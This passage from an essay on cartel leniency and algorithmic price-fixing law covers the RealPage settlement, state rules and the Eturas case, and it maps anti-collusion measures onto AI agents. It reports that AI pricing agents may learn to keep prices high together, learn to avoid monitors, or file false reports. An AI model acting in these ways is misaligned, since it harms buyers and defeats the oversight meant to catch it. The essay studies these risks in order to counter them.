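Suppose two firms each expect to gain another 30 from fixing prices, and the fine is 100 each. If both stay silent, investigators catch them with probability *p*. If both try to confess, each has an equal chance of being first. The payoffs to one firm are these:

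| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 30 − 100*p* | −100 |
| **Confess** | 0 | −50 |

A firm that confessed would pay 100 if there were no leniency. Leniency makes confessing the better choice whatever the partner does, as long as *p* is above 30%.

Leniency can work even when investigators are less likely to succeed. If *p* is 20%, two silent firms gain 10 each, but a firm that stays silent while its partner confesses loses 100. A firm then does better by staying silent only if it is more than five-sixths sure that its partner will too. A long history of trust can give firms that confidence and so protect a cartel from leniency.

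The rewards for confessing can be very large. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites the European Commission's case against a cartel of truck makers. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion.

The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that investigators miss. Nathan Miller, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), studied how the number of discoveries changed after the United States strengthened its leniency programme in 1993. If leniency exposes more cartels, discoveries should jump at first. If it also deters firms from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level. Discoveries in the United States followed this pattern, and Miller estimated that leniency raised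 the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels form by 59%.

Other evidence is more mixed. Steffen Brenner (2009) found that Europe's 1996 leniency programme shortened investigations, but he found no clear sign that it made cartels less stable. In a laboratory experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2012), leniency reduced the number of cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. When the researchers also paid people for reporting, participants reported cartels systematically and prices fell.

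### Do these rules carry over to AI agents?

Idowu and colleagues sort human measures against collusion into five classes and propose a counterpart for each. Their proposals are mostly untested.

| Human measure | Counterpart for AI agents | Who could apply it | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower reward in training, loss of tools or channels, suspension | Developers and platforms | The owner relaunches a slightly altered copy |
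| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first agent to report, bounties for catching others | Platforms and regulators | Agents don't know they are colluding, or file false reports |
| Monitoring and audits | Full logs, overseer agents, random checks | Platforms and outside auditors | Similar training looks like coordination, and agents learn to avoid detection |
| Market design | Sealed offers, delayed data, varied models, new entrants | Platforms | Honest cooperation suffers too |
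| Governance | Separate teams to build and police agents, staged release, a human-operated shutdown | Companies, outside auditors and governments | People can't review millions of decisions a day |

A fine that would deter a firm deters an AI agent only if the agent's designers make it take the penalty into account, for example through training. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which pricing programs lost reward when they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and large penalties almost eliminated it. Such a rule discourages any seller from being the first to raise its price, but it might do little about sellers that already charge the same high price, since none of them would be above the average.

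Owners can also evade penalties on individual agents. If a platform bans an agent, its owner can change 1% of its parameters and launch it under a new name. A penalty on the owner is harder to escape, because replacing a company costs much more than copying a program.

Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving agents a trust score based on past compliance, so that low scorers get fewer valuable deals. The score could create another loop like the one it is meant to correct, because an agent that a rival falsely accused would get fewer chances to show that it was honest.

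A more basic problem with leniency is that an agent can't confess to collusion it doesn't recognise. Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high have no meeting or message to report. Banerjee (2023) avoids this problem by rewarding price cuts instead of confessions. In the earlier two-seller example, retaliation lowers a firm's profit from 1,012.5 a round to 900. If a regulator promised to pay the first firm that cut its price 112.5 for every round of retaliation, undercutting would be profitable however patient the firms were. In Banerjee's model, the sellers foresee this and compete, so the regulator never has to pay. A real regulator would have to distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition, and agents might alternate between colluding and defecting to collect the money.

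Market design is promising because nobody has to prove what an agent intended. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, prices fell when agents couldn't see their rival's price. Bringing in a new competitor has also worked in human markets. Three French mobile operators had avoided offering low-cost plans, but all three launched budget brands after a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. But some of these designs conflict with the measures that help honest strangers trade. For instance, if a platform keeps changing agents' names to prevent stable partnerships, it also erases the records that make it safe to deal with someone new.

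### What the law on pricing software covers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, applies only when firms have made an agreement. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains that firms generally don't break this law by merely watching each other and charging similar prices, unless further evidence suggests they coordinated.

The most prominent case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The federal government and several states sued the company in August 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), competing landlords shared private data such as signed leases and occupancy forecasts, and RealPage used the data to recommend rents to all of them. Rules in the software, called guardrails, allegedly tended to push rents above what they would have been under competition. The department also alleged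 that RealPage's private data shut out rival software makers that didn't collect such data.

A judge approved the federal settlement with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. It may still train its models on some private data, but only if the data are at least a year old and don't come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and a monitor will check the company's compliance for three years. The software can still use public data, including competitors' advertised rents.

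States have gone further in different ways. A California law in force since January 2026 restricts the use of a "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method by which two or more parties use competitors' data to influence prices. As Brumfield (2026) notes in *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion*, the data can be public, but the law applies only if the parties use the algorithm as part of an agreement or someone coerces others to follow it. Connecticut bans rent-setting software that relies on competitors' private data, according to the National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*.

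A federal court blocked New York's broader rule for landlords on 29 September 2026. The court treated software's rent recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects, and found that the rule probably restricted too much of it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the judge objected in particular that the rule did not distinguish between public and private data. The decision is preliminary, the court called it a "close call", and New York has asked for reconsideration. The state's separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete remains in force. New Jersey's law, which takes effect in July 2027, is tied to private data and so may be easier to defend.

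A bill in Congress would let courts presume an agreement when firms share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm, but Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted* reported that it was still in committee.

To establish collusion, European Union law also requires some coordination, though less than a formal agreement. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message that it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume that an agency that knew of the message had taken part in the coordination, unless it had, for example, publicly distanced itself or reported the matter to the authorities. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm, much as it is for an employee. EU law still lets firms adapt independently to what their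 competitors do.

Suppose two shops separately buy language-model agents, tell them to maximise long-run profit, and let them read each other's public prices. The agents may well keep prices high, as the patient sellers did in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues. The shops haven't agreed on anything, shared private data or coerced anyone, so the rules above probably wouldn't apply to them. Even if both agents ran on the same model and a court called it a common pricing algorithm, California's law would require an agreement or coercion.

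The five purchasing agents are even further from breaking these laws, because firms are generally free to choose their suppliers and nobody agreed to boycott the newcomer. LAist's *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) reports that the governor signed California's COMPETE Act, which extends the state's antitrust law to businesses acting alone (CalMatters, 2026). The act might apply to a powerful platform that deliberately shut out newcomers, but probably not to five ordinary buyers that each keep using a supplier they trust.

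### Giving outsiders a voice

Outsiders already have some rights to complain. American law lets the public comment before a court approves a federal antitrust settlement. The government received eight comments on the RealPage settlement, considered them and kept its terms, according to the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026). Renters got more by suing. In October 2026 a judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million between renters and dozens of landlords, as Monterose (2026) reported in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. Legislators don't always grant a private right to sue, and they removed it from the COMPETE Act's rule on single businesses before it passed, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Senate Strips Private Right of Action* (2026).

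A right to complain helps only people who know they have lost something. A renter knows the rent, but the new supplier may never learn why it gets no orders. Somebody also has to read the complaints, and nobody did in the Google DeepMind experiment.

Representation could help earlier, while a group is still writing its rules. A representative of untried suppliers could ask the five buyers to set aside some trial orders, or to stop letting one failed delivery shut a supplier out everywhere. In many American states, a public consumer advocate plays a similar role, speaking for households when an electricity or gas utility asks to raise its rates. The protocols that AI agents use with one another seem to have no established equivalent. The choice of representative would matter, because adding more buyers would widen participation without giving suppliers or customers a say. Ogilvie (2020), in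 *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness*, draws a related distinction between how many people take part in an institution and how inclusive it is towards society.

Courts and governments have already made firms answer for the pricing software they use. Besides the renters' settlements, the landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). This kind of liability doesn't require an agent to fear punishment or keep the same identity, because the company pays.

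Liability deters only if the payment is large enough. In the two-seller example, price fixing earns the firms an extra 225 a round between them, while buyers pay 675 more for the units they still buy. If the firms only had to hand back their gain, they would risk nothing by colluding. If they had to repay the 675, collusion would become unprofitable once the chance of having to repay exceeded one in three. American antitrust law lets victims claim three times their damages, which lowers that threshold to one in nine.

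None of the laws above makes a company liable merely because its agent learned on its own to keep prices high. A law could, but courts would have to work out the competitive price, and honest sellers with unusual costs might end up paying too. A narrower rule could make a company liable only if it left its agent unchanged after an auditor showed it that the agent was keeping prices high. In *Eturas*, an agency's liability similarly depended on whether it knew about the discount cap and how it responded.
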